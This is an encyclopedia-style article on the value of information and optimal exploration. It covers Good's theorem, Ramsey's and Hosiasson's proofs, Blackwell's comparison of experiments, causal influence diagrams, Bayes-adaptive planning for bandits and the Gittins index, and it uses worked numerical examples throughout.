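# Value of information and optimal exploration: curiosity as a means to any goal

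## Background: goals, beliefs and two kinds of curiosity

In decision theory, the value of information is the gain an agent can expect from making an observation before it decides, compared with deciding at once. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Few agents know exactly how to get what they want, so most have some reason to find things out first, whether or not they enjoy doing so. Philosophers and statisticians have asked since the early twentieth century how widely this reason applies. Computer scientists who build machines that learn by trial and error have also asked whether it can serve every purpose that curiosity serves in people and animals.

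A simple example is a prospector deciding whether to drill for oil. The figures come from Harvard's *Unit IV Case Study*, a teaching problem adapted from an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Drilling costs $70,000, and the hole may be dry, wet or soaking. The prospector can first pay $10,000 for a seismic sounding, which will show no underground structure (a bad sign), an open structure (middling) or a closed one (very good). The table gives his profit from drilling, after the drilling cost, and the probability he assigns to each combination of hole and seismic result.

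| Hole | Profit if he drills | No structure | Open structure | Closed structure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | −$70,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Wet | $50,000 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Soaking | $200,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

If he drills at once, he makes $20,000 on average. If he tests first, he can drill unless the sounding shows no structure, in which case drilling would lose about $30,500 on average. This plan makes $32,500 on average before the cost of the sounding, so the sounding is worth $12,500 to him. It costs $10,000, so he buys it and makes $22,500 on average. (A sounding that never erred would be worth $35,000, which is the most he should pay for any information about the site.) Wanting money is enough to make him seek the information, since the calculation assigns no value to learning about geology for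 its own sake.

### What the word "curiosity" runs together

Someone watching the prospector might still call him curious. Nate Soares, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes three meanings of the word in a blog post, *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. Curiosity can be a set of useful behaviours: noticing what is odd, investigating it, and continuing until an explanation turns up. The prospector is curious only in this sense. Curiosity can also be an inner drive, through which evolution produced those behaviours in animals, or something people care about for its own sake, as part of a good life.

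In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky divide human curiosity further. They argue that the impulse to investigate and the pleasure of following it are separate pieces of mental machinery, and that approving of that pleasure, in oneself or in a raccoon trying to open a container, requires additional machinery.

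Experiments give good evidence that the drive exists and that hunger does not explain it. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel 2023), a philosophical study, reviews more than a century of them. When rats that had gone 24 hours without food came back to cages with fresh bedding, they explored the bedding before they touched the food in plain view. In another experiment, researchers left human volunteers alone for four minutes with a box of trick pens. Some pens were harmless, some were sure to give a shock, and some might or might not give one. Although they learned nothing they could use, the volunteers clicked an average of about four of the uncertain pens, compared with fewer than two of the harmless ones and one of those sure to give a shock.

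It is harder to say whether a rat in its bedding also values knowledge. Nagel argues that curiosity is an intrinsic desire for knowledge even in creatures that cannot think about knowledge, because they can still feel surprise, which can serve as the reward. The philosopher Peter Carruthers at first held only that curiosity triggers actions that tend to lead to knowledge, much as fear triggers running, which tends to lead to safety. The animal need not represent either result. He has since accepted that signals meaning roughly "not known" and "learning is happening" play a part.

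The theory needs to distinguish instrumental from terminal curiosity. Instrumental curiosity is seeking information because one expects it to help with some other goal, as the prospector does. Terminal curiosity is valuing information or learning for its own sake. The same drive can count as either, depending on whether one considers why it evolved or what the animal wants. Natural selection may well have favoured exploration in rats because explorers found more food and more escape routes, but it does not follow that a rat explores its bedding to find its next meal.

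### Goals and beliefs

Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. It need not rise in proportion to money. The prospector has $100,000 and would only just accept a bet with an even chance of losing all of it or gaining $300,000. The bet gains $100,000 on average, so someone who cared only about average dollars would readily accept it. The prospector only just accepts because his first $100,000 matters to him as much as the next $300,000 would.

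In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few coherence conditions chooses as if it assigned a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each outcome, then took the act with the highest expected utility. Torsell (2024) sets out the result in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent wants, which could be money, grandchildren or rare stamps, so decision theorists can prove things about "any goal" without listing goals.

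Beliefs change with evidence. The probability that an agent gives to a hypothesis before an observation is its prior, and the probability it gives afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other: multiply the prior by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of the observation. In the table, 60 per cent of dry holes go with "no structure" (0.30 out of 0.50), so the prospector's belief in a dry hole moves as follows:

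- before the sounding: 0.50
- after "no structure": 0.60 × 0.50 ÷ 0.41 = 0.73

A closed structure would instead have lowered his probability to 0.21. He cannot know in advance whether it will rise or fall, but he can work out what he would do in each case, which is all the sum above requires.

### Choosing again and again

The prospector makes only two decisions. Most of the theory concerns agents that act repeatedly and learn as they go, and its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the standard setup. At each step the agent perceives something about its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Reward is utility received a step at a time, and the agent's task is to make the long-run total large. A policy is a rule that gives an action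 for every history of observations the agent might have. For example, the prospector's policy might be to commission the sounding, then drill unless it shows no structure.

An agent's horizon is how many future steps it takes into account. Some agents have a deadline and add up rewards until then. Others discount, multiplying a reward's value by a fixed factor for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. One can read the factor as an interest rate, or as the chance of surviving another step. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best action can depend on the horizon, using an agent that must pick one of three paths. With five steps to go, the first path earns 6 and the others nothing. With no deadline and a discount factor of 0.9, the paths are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the agent should take the second. If only the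 average reward over an endless future matters, it should take the third.

Horizons matter for curiosity because learning means giving something up now for a benefit that comes later, if at all. Exploration is acting in order to learn, and exploitation is acting on what one already believes is best. The bandit problem is the simplest setting in which the two conflict. An agent has a limited number of pulls on several slot machines ("one-armed bandits", hence "arms" for the options). Each machine pays out with its own fixed probability, which the agent does not know. If the agent starts by treating every payout probability as equally likely, then after *n* pulls and *w* wins on a machine, Bayes' rule gives (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the chance that the next pull pays. That chance is 0.58 for a machine that has paid 6 times in 10 and 0.50 for one the agent has never tried, so the agent currently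 expects more from the familiar machine. But the untried one might pay 80 per cent of the time, and an agent that always acts on its current beliefs may never find out. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that the longer the game lasts, the more an agent loses by settling too early on the wrong machine, and so the more it should explore.

Playing a slot machine does not change it, but in a Markov decision process, actions also move the agent from one state to another, as steps do in a maze. The next state and the reward depend, possibly with some randomness, only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A bandit problem is the special case with a single state. Exploring is harder with many states, because the agent may have to pass through many unrewarding ones before it can try what it is unsure about.

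### Measuring what an observation teaches

The value of information is measured in the units of the goal, which for the prospector are dollars. Another measure depends only on how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs, whatever the goal. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how quickly we can distinguish one probability distribution from another using observations from the first. When the divergence is large, a few draws from the first distribution are enough to show that they did not come from the second. A divergence of zero means the two distributions are the same.

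Information gain is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018), a paper on machines that plan their own exploration, interprets it as the number of bits the agent has gathered about its environment. The prospector gains 0.20 bits about the hole from "no structure", 0.30 from "closed structure", and 0.015 from "open structure", which barely changes his odds. The sounding yields 0.16 bits on average, weighting each finding by its probability.

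An observation can be informative but have no monetary value. If a court forbade all drilling at the site, the sounding would still yield 0.16 bits on average, but it would be worth nothing to a man who wants only money. An agent built to maximise information gain would want it as much as before. Laurent Orseau, a researcher on idealised agents, and his colleagues designed such an agent, the knowledge-seeking agent, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) traces its construction to this use of the KL divergence.

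Designers can also reward a learner for something that tends to accompany learning, such as novelty or surprise. A reward for something other than the designer's own objective is called an intrinsic reward, and it is the closest thing a machine has to a drive. It does not guarantee that the machine learns much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a device with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At start-up the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the device, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or it can leave the device uninspected and keep the display on. The display shows random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows, so watching it teaches the agent nothing about the device. An agent rewarded for improbable observations still keeps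 the display on, at every discount factor.

### One question and four answers

Is wanting something else enough to make an agent investigate, or must evolution or a designer add a separate drive to do so? Nagel points out that artificial learners without any curiosity gain knowledge while pursuing rewards, and that they do as well as any learner could in some environments but much worse than curious learners in others. The answer depends largely on whether the agent has unlimited computation or only a little time and memory, and on whether we judge it by its own beliefs or by the world it is actually in. These differences have led to four views.

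In the first kind of curiosity, an agent seeks information because it helps achieve the agent's goals, whatever they are. Frank Ramsey, Savage, and the statistician I. J. Good each proved a version of the claim that free information never lowers the expected utility a coherent agent can achieve. Ramsey's proof is in his note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), published sixty years after his death. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI could get the benefits of curiosity by estimating the value of information.

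Orseau, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter hold that maximising expected reward explores too little: Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, find this failing even in AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which plans perfectly from a prior over every computable environment. (The point is not common ground; *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as solving the exploration trade-off implicitly.)

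The reinforcement learning researchers Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg hold that a learner with limited abilities can serve its designer's goal better if the designer builds in some curiosity. A commenter under Soares's post raises a similar worry, that although a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, something has to make it that capable first.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the designers of knowledge-seeking agents, including Orseau, hold that knowledge can itself be the goal. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of several idealised agents, defines a knowledge-seeking agent as one that receives no outside reward and gains utility from what it learns. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike concludes that such an agent has no exploitation to weigh against exploration.

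## The view that information is worth having for any goal

The prospector paid for a sounding because one possible result would have stopped him from drilling. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that the same reasoning applies to every agent that maximises expected utility. If such an agent can make a free observation before it chooses, observing never lowers its expected utility, and raises it whenever some possible result would make another act better than the one it would otherwise have taken.

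Good published the proof in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, to answer a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. Ayer's example, which Torsell recounts, is a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse's probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it differs from its probability given everything the bettor knows about the race. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, so Ayer asked why the bettor should use the one based on more evidence. Good answered that the bettor can expect to do better by using it.

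### A safe act and a risky act

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe act that yields 50 units of utility and a risky act that yields 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky act yields 40 on average, so the agent takes the safe one.

Gross, in *Value of Information*, pictures an expert who is always right as a clairvoyant. If the agent consults one before choosing, it learns with probability 0.4 that the risky act will succeed, and gets 100. Otherwise it takes the safe 50. The average is 70, compared with 50 without the clairvoyant, so perfect information is worth 20, and no test of whether the risky act will succeed can be worth more.

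Real tests make mistakes. The table compares the clairvoyant with two tests that err equally often in both directions.

| Test is right | Chance of a favourable result | Chance the risky act pays, after a favourable result | Same, after an unfavourable result | Average utility | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 50 | 0 |
| 80% of the time | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 60 | 10 |
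| Always | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 70 | 20 |

The risky act beats the safe one only if its chance of success is above 0.5. A favourable result from the 80 per cent test raises that chance to 0.73, so the agent switches to the risky act. The same result from the 55 per cent test raises it only to 0.45, so the agent takes the safe act whatever the result. That test therefore has no value, although it changes the agent's beliefs by about 0.007 bits on average. A test of this kind has value only if its accuracy is above 60 per cent, and each percentage point above that adds half a unit.

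The value of 10 is an average. After the 80 per cent test, the agent rightly chooses the risky act with probability 0.32 and gains 50, or wrongly chooses it with probability 0.12 and loses 50. The average gain is therefore (0.32 × 50) − (0.12 × 50) = 16 − 6 = 10.

Evidence can mislead even when it is true. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so he stays in. If he learns that it isn't raining, going out averages 10 and he goes. If it is windy, he gets 6 instead of the 8 he would have got by staying in. Finding out whether it was raining was still sensible, because the expected gain beforehand was 1.33.

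### Good's proof

Let *i* stand for the possible states of the world, *j* for the acts and *k* for the possible results of the observation. The agent gives state *i* the probability P(*i*), thinks that result *k* would occur in that state with probability P(*k* | *i*), and gets utility *u*(*j*, *i*) from act *j* in that state. Define

*g*(*j*, *k*) = Σᵢ P(*i*) P(*k* | *i*) *u*(*j*, *i*).

This is the part of act *j*'s expected utility that comes from cases in which the result would be *k*. The proof then takes three steps.

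1. Suppose the agent chooses at once. The expected utility of act *j* is the sum of *g*(*j*, *k*) over all results, because exactly one result would occur. The agent takes the act with the largest sum, so it expects maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*j*, *k*).
2. Suppose it looks first. After result *k* it takes the act that maximises Σᵢ P(*i* | *k*) *u*(*j*, *i*). That result has probability P(*k*), and by Bayes' rule P(*k*) P(*i* | *k*) = P(*i*) P(*k* | *i*). Result *k* therefore contributes maxⱼ *g*(*j*, *k*), and the whole plan is worth Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*j*, *k*).
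3. Let *j\** be the act the agent would have chosen at once. For each result, the largest *g*(*j*, *k*) is at least *g*(*j\**, *k*), because *j\** is still available. Adding up over the results gives Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*j*, *k*).

In words, the average of the maxima is never below the maximum of the averages. The values of *g* for the 80 per cent test make this easy to see:

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result | Total |
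|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Risky act | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Larger of the two | 32 | 28 | 60 |

An agent that chooses at once has to pick a single row and collect its total, while one that looks first can pick the larger entry in each column. The agent that looks first cannot do worse, because it can still pick the same row in every column.

The two sides are equal when *j\** is among the best acts after every possible result. Otherwise looking is strictly better. Pettigrew states the condition this way, which is more exact than the common remark that information has value if it might affect the decision. For example, after a favourable result from a test that is right 60 per cent of the time, the two acts tie at 50, so the agent might switch to the risky act but would gain nothing by it.

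Pettigrew also gives an argument without algebra. After seeing the result, the agent never rates the act it now prefers below the one it would have chosen without looking. It knows beforehand that this will be true whatever the result. Savage held that if you would prefer one option to another on learning that a proposition is true, and also on learning that it is false, you should prefer it already. By that principle, the agent should prefer to look.

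### What the proof assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out conditions that Good's note leaves mostly implicit, and Pettigrew adds one about the evidence itself. Together with the requirement that looking be free, they are:

- The agent maximises expected utility in Savage's sense, in which the probabilities of the states do not depend on which act it chooses.
- Looking changes neither the state nor what the acts can achieve. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to use it, he is sure that it is dry, because he has already lit it to check.
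- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best act. A prisoner fails this condition if he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.
- The result is true, and the possible results divide up the possibilities, so that exactly one of them can occur in each state of the world.
- Looking costs nothing. If it has a cost in the same units as utility, the agent should subtract the cost from the value, as the prospector did with his $10,000.

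Free information can be harmful when some of these conditions fail, but the theorem itself is a piece of arithmetic that nobody disputes.

### Who proved it first

John Maynard Keynes raised the question before Ayer did. He asked in 1921 whether, of two equal probabilities, we should prefer to act on the one that rests on more knowledge, and he found the matter "highly perplexing". Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, spent an academic year at Cambridge and then published an answer in the journal *Mind* in 1931. Few later writers on the subject noticed her answer.

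Hosiasson compared two long series of bets, one made with more information than the other. Torsell explains her argument with a bag of coloured coins. Red coins land heads with probability 0.8 and blue ones with probability 0.3. 40 per cent of the coins are red, so the average probability of heads is 0.5. Someone who bets $1 at even odds without seeing the colours gains nothing on average. Someone who sees the colours can bet on heads for red coins and tails for blue ones, and gains an average of 48 cents a flip.

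Hosiasson's first argument assumed that probabilities match the frequencies of events, so the better-informed bettor actually ends up richer. She then argued from expected gains, which let her drop most of that assumption. Torsell considers Good's theorem more general, since Hosiasson worked with one highly structured problem. Pettigrew, however, credits her with showing that one observation is worth at least as much as another if it settles everything the other does. Good's theorem follows from this result.

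Savage proved a version of the theorem in 1954, and Good cited textbooks from the 1960s that had partly anticipated it. He thought the main merit of his own note was that it connected Ayer's puzzle with rational choice, a link that Ayer and sixteen other philosophers of science had missed at the conference where Ayer presented the puzzle. Ayer had asked about evidence already in hand, though, while Good's proof concerned evidence still to be gathered. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and that it takes almost no effort.

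Ramsey had found a different proof in the 1920s, and it is the easiest to picture. He considered how the expected utility of the best available act depends on the probability *p* of some unknown proposition. In the example above, the proposition is that the risky act will succeed. The graph of expected utility against *p* is flat at 50 until *p* reaches 0.5, then climbs along the line 100*p*. Each act's expected utility is a straight line, and the agent always chooses the act whose line is highest, so the graph can bend upwards but never downwards.

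An observation replaces the agent's present probability with one of several posteriors, which average out to the original probability. With the 80 per cent test, 0.4 becomes either 0.14 or 0.73. A straight line between the points on the graph above those two values has a height of 60 at 0.4, which is the expected utility of looking first. The graph itself is only 50 high at 0.4, so the value of the test is 10. With the 55 per cent test, both points lie on the flat part of the graph, so there is no gap between the line and the graph, and the test has no value.

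Ramsey assumed that the agent could adjust its acts by small degrees, as an investor can choose how much to invest. His graph therefore bends everywhere, and any relevant information has some value. Suppose a forecaster has to name a number between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the risky act succeeds and 0 if not. The best number is the current probability, 0.4, which gives an average penalty of 0.240. The 55 per cent test reduces this to 0.238, although it was worth nothing to an agent with only two acts to choose from.

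### Evidence the agent is unsure of

Good's agent learns the result of its test with certainty. Suppose instead that it hears the result of the 80 per cent test over a bad telephone line and ends up 70 per cent sure that the result was favourable. Under a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the agent keeps the probabilities that go with each possible result and weights them by its new confidence in that result, which gives 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.55, just enough to make the risky act the better one. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that free evidence of this kind never lowers expected utility either, and that the theorem of Savage and Good is a special case.

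Skyrms showed that the theorem needs even less than Jeffrey's rule. The agent only has to trust its later probabilities, meaning that its present probability for a proposition, given that its later probability for it will be 0.7, is also 0.7. Its possible later probabilities then average out to its present one, and the theorem follows from Ramsey's picture. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent changes its mind, so it also covers someone who does so just by thinking a problem over.

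### What "nearly any goal" means

The proof uses utilities only as numbers, so it holds whatever they measure. An agent's goal determines which act is best in each state, and therefore whether an observation could change the agent's choice. Even agents with opposed goals may want the same information. For example, a general besieging a town and the commander defending it would both like to know whether a relief army is coming.

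Even a clairvoyant's information has no value for some goals. It has none when all the agent's acts are equally good, as they are for an agent whose only wish is that it had rained last Tuesday, since no act can change the past. The same holds when one act is best in every state. If the safe act in the example yielded 100, the agent would take it whatever the clairvoyant said. An agent that wants only to sit still, and always can, would likewise sit still whatever it learned. Perfect information has some value whenever no single act is at least as good as the rest in every state the agent thinks possible.

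Such goals are unusual, by a rough calculation. If the utilities of *m* acts in *n* states are set at random, each act is equally likely to be the best one in any given state, so the chance that one act is best in all of them is *m*^(1−*n*). That is 1 in 81 with three acts and five states, and about 1 in 20,000 with three acts and ten states. Real goals are not random, though, and people often face choices in which one option is plainly best. The calculation also assumes perfect information, and a weaker source, like the 55 per cent test, can easily be useless for an ordinary goal. So the theorem gives nearly every agent a reason to want some information, though not all of it. How much an agent should give up for information also depends on what is at stake.

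### Comparing sources of information

Good's theorem compares an observation with no observation. Comparing two observations is harder, because each might suit different goals. The statistician David Blackwell addressed this problem in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), where an experiment is any source of information about the state of the world. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one source is at least as informative as another if every agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility can do at least as well with it, whatever the agent's goal. An equivalent test, which doesn't refer to goals, is whether adding random noise to the first source can reproduce the second.

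For example, reversing the result of the 80 per cent test with probability 5/12 produces a test that is right 55 per cent of the time. Anyone who has the better test can do this and then act exactly as an owner of the worse test would, so the better test cannot leave them worse off. It is harder to prove the converse, that if one source serves every goal at least as well as another, the second can be reproduced by randomly altering the results of the first. The statisticians Sherman and Stein proved this for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. Good's theorem corresponds to the case in which the worse source is pure noise, such as a coin toss.

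Often neither source can be used to simulate the other, and which is worth more then depends on the goal. Suppose test A gives a favourable result whenever the risky act will succeed, but also half the time when it will fail. Test B gives a favourable result only when the act will succeed, but misses half of those cases. When the safe act yields 50, A is worth 5 and B is worth 10. When the safe act yields 30, A is worth 9 and B only 4. The agent would now take the risky act without any test, so it gains most from a reliable warning against it. Test A gives an unfavourable result only when the act will fail, and does so in half of those cases.

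In 1966, the decision analyst Ronald Howard made the theory practical by calculating how much it would be worth to resolve each uncertainty in a decision. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells his example, in which a building firm makes a sealed bid for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and must decide how much to pay a spy to learn the lowest competing bid. The firm thinks its own cost could be anywhere from zero to $1 million and the lowest competing bid anywhere from zero to $2 million, with all values equally likely and the two amounts independent. Its best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an average profit of $281,250. Learning the lowest competing bid would double that average profit, while learning its own cost would add only about $10,400.

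Learning both would add about $302,100, which is about $10,400 more than the sum of the two separate gains. Each fact is more useful to a firm that already knows the other, because only a firm that knows both can stay out exactly when the competing bid is below its own cost. An agent that values each piece of information separately can therefore underestimate what several pieces are worth together.

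### Reading the incentive off a diagram

All these calculations need a full set of probabilities and utilities, but the causal structure of a problem is sometimes enough on its own to show that an observation would be useless. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) represent a decision problem as a diagram with nodes for the decision, the utility and other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

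Their running example is a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its goal. Fitness depends on calories eaten and on physical activity. The program cannot observe activity directly, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker. There is also a noisy estimate of distance walked, calculated from the step count alone. Observing activity would help the program, and the step count helps as a substitute. The distance estimate adds nothing because the program already has the step count.

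The general criterion traces paths through the diagram. Take a variable that the decision does not affect. Observing it can be useful only if some path carries information from it to a utility that the decision does affect, given what else the agent observes. Two rules determine which paths are open, and both count the agent's own decision as something it observes:

- Where one variable causes the next in a chain, or where two variables share a common cause, information passes through the middle variable unless the agent already observes it.
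- Where two variables share a common effect, information passes between them only if the agent observes that effect or something further downstream. News of an earthquake says something about whether there has been a burglary only to someone who knows that the burglar alarm rang.

One path from the distance estimate to fitness runs back through the step count to physical activity and then to fitness. The program observes the step count, which blocks this path. The program's own choice of calories also counts as observed, so it blocks any path that reaches fitness through that choice. If the program lost access to the tracker, the path through physical activity would open and the estimate could become useful.

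Other researchers had already proved that an observation that fails this test has no value under any probabilities and utilities. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave the first correct proof of the converse for a single decision. It showed that whenever a variable passes, some probabilities and utilities make it worth observing. This does not follow from the path rules alone, because a variable can carry information about the utility without changing which act is best, so the proof has to construct a case in which the best act changes.

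A variable that passes the criterion may therefore still be worthless in a particular case. The 55 per cent test has no value, but it passes because its diagram, which leaves out the numbers, is the same as that of the 80 per cent test. The criterion is most useful for ruling observations out. Everitt and Carey apply it to a program that predicts applicants' university grades, in an imagined group of students where grades depend on schooling and gender affects neither. The program has a reason to look at an applicant's school but not at their gender.

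## How an optimal plan explores without a drive to explore

Good's theorem assumes that an agent gives up nothing by gathering information. An agent that learns by acting gives up rewards it could have had elsewhere, and the theorem doesn't determine whether the information is worth that loss. In principle, the agent can work this out exactly by treating its own beliefs as part of the situation it plans for.

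### Beliefs as part of the state

An agent that knows a Markov decision process can calculate the best policy. The mathematician Richard Bellman, who had studied the two-armed bandit, found a way to do this when the agent doesn't know how its environment responds. *A comparison study of optimal and suboptimal intervention policies*, a paper on controlling networks of genes, recounts that he replaced the state of the process with a "hyperstate", which pairs the physical state with an information state summarising what the agent has observed so far. The agent can assign a probability to each possible response from the environment and use Bayes' rule to work out what it would believe afterwards. It therefore knows the rules by which the hyperstate changes, so the learning problem becomes an ordinary planning problem with many more states.

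For a slot machine, the information state is a count of payouts and pulls. If a machine has paid 6 times in 10 pulls, another pull moves the agent to "7 in 11" with probability 7/12 and to "6 in 11" otherwise.

Control engineers also reached this conclusion. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the idea that a controller working on an unfamiliar machine must both steer it and find out how it responds. Feldbaum (1964), in *On a class of dual control learning systems*, described a control signal that combines trial actions "of a cognitive nature" (exploration) with actions that bring the machine to the required state (exploitation).

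Computer scientists now mostly use the version in Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, a doctoral thesis on the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its state is the pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is the state of the environment and *b* is the agent's belief, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. Let V(*s*, *b*) be the most reward the agent can expect from that point on, with γ as the discount factor. Then

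V(*s*, *b*) = maxₐ [ R(*s*, *b*, *a*) + γ Σₒ P(*o* | *s*, *b*, *a*) V(*s′*, *b′*) ].

This is the Bellman equation for the problem, and a policy that solves it is Bayes-optimal. R is the immediate reward the agent expects from action *a*, averaged over its beliefs. The sum runs over every observation *o* the agent might make next, which includes the new state *s′* and the reward. Each observation leads to a new belief *b′*, the posterior.

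The value of information enters through the last term, V(*s′*, *b′*), because the agent will make its later choices with the beliefs it has by then. If *b* replaced *b′* there, the agent would plan as though it would never learn anything, and it would see no point in a test. With *b′*, an action that gives up some reward now can have the highest total. The equation includes no reward for novelty, surprise or learning. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out that the optimal agent is greedy. At every step it takes the action with the highest value, and the values already include the benefit of exploring.

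The goal need not be a stream of rewards. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) keeps the pair of state and belief but gives the agent a logical specification to satisfy, which could be "reach the depot, and never enter the corridor". The best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the specification, and it explores as far as exploring raises that probability.

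### A familiar arm and an untried one

The simplest interesting case has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.6. The agent has never tried the other and treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so it expects a reward of 0.5 from a pull. It has a fixed number of pulls and doesn't discount future rewards.

With one pull left, the agent should take the known arm. With two, it can use the result of pulling the unknown arm to choose its second pull. There is a 0.5 chance that the unknown arm pays, in which case its estimated chance of paying rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. Otherwise the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to the known arm, which has an expected payoff of 0.6. This plan is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.667) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.133, which is less than the 1.2 expected from pulling the known arm twice.

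The calculation for four pulls works backwards in the same way:

- If the first pull on the unknown arm fails, the agent takes the known arm for the remaining three, which are worth 1.8.
- If it pays, the agent pulls the arm again. With probability 2/3 it pays a second time, the estimate rises to 0.75, and the last two pulls are worth 1.5. With probability 1/3 it fails, the estimate drops back to 0.5, and the agent returns to the known arm for 1.2. The three pulls after a first success are thus worth 2/3 × (1 + 1.5) + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067.
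- Trying the unknown arm first is therefore worth 0.5 × (1 + 2.067) + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.433, compared with 2.400 for starting with the known arm.

| Pulls left | Known arm first | Unknown arm first | Later reward gained by trying the unknown arm | Break-even rate of the known arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 0.033 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | 0.083 | 0.591 |
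| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | 0.133 | 0.616 |

Trying the unknown arm always lowers the expected reward of that pull by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5. The later gain depends on how many pulls remain in which to use a success, and it first exceeds the loss when four pulls are left. The agent's beliefs about the arm are the same in every row. An agent that ignored the chance of learning would value the unknown arm at 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 in the last row and would never try it.

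The optimal plan sticks with the unknown arm for as long as it keeps paying. This does not depend on the particular numbers. In *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, Berry proved a "stay-on-a-winner" rule for two independent arms of unknown quality and a fixed number of pulls. If an arm was the right choice and it pays, it is the right choice again.

### The Gittins index

The last column of the table gives the known arm's payout rate at which the agent would do equally well pulling either arm first. This break-even rate combines the uncertain arm's expected payout and the value of what the agent might learn by pulling it into a single number. The statistician John Gittins showed that, for an important class of problems, an agent needs only these numbers to choose optimally.

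His index applies to an agent with no deadline that discounts the future. An arm's index is the fixed payment per turn at which the agent would be equally happy to take the payment forever or to pull the arm at least once, with the option of switching to the payment at any time afterwards. The optimal policy is to compute each arm's index separately and pull the arm with the highest index. This result was surprising. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells a story in which a well-known researcher, asked what he would say if told that the bandit problem had been solved, replied that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved.

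This saves a lot of computation, because the agent never has to consider the arms jointly. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) treats each patient as a pull and each treatment as an arm, and notes that one table of index values works for any number of treatments.

Scully and Terenin explain the idea with boxes, and their example shows why it isn't enough to value one observation at a time. An agent already has 10 in an open box and can keep the contents of only one box. Opening either of two others costs 1. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, while box B holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open just one, A would be better, with an expected gain of 1 compared with 0.6 for B. But the agent is free to open both, so it should start with B, which is worth 11.4 on average, after costs, compared with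 11.3 for starting with A.

The index gives the right order. A box's index is the sum in hand at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. For A, the sum *g* has to satisfy ½ × (14 − *g*) = 1, which gives 12. For B, ⅕ × (18 − *g*) = 1 gives 13. B has the higher index, so the agent opens it first and stops if it finds 18. If B is empty, the agent still has the 10 and can try A.

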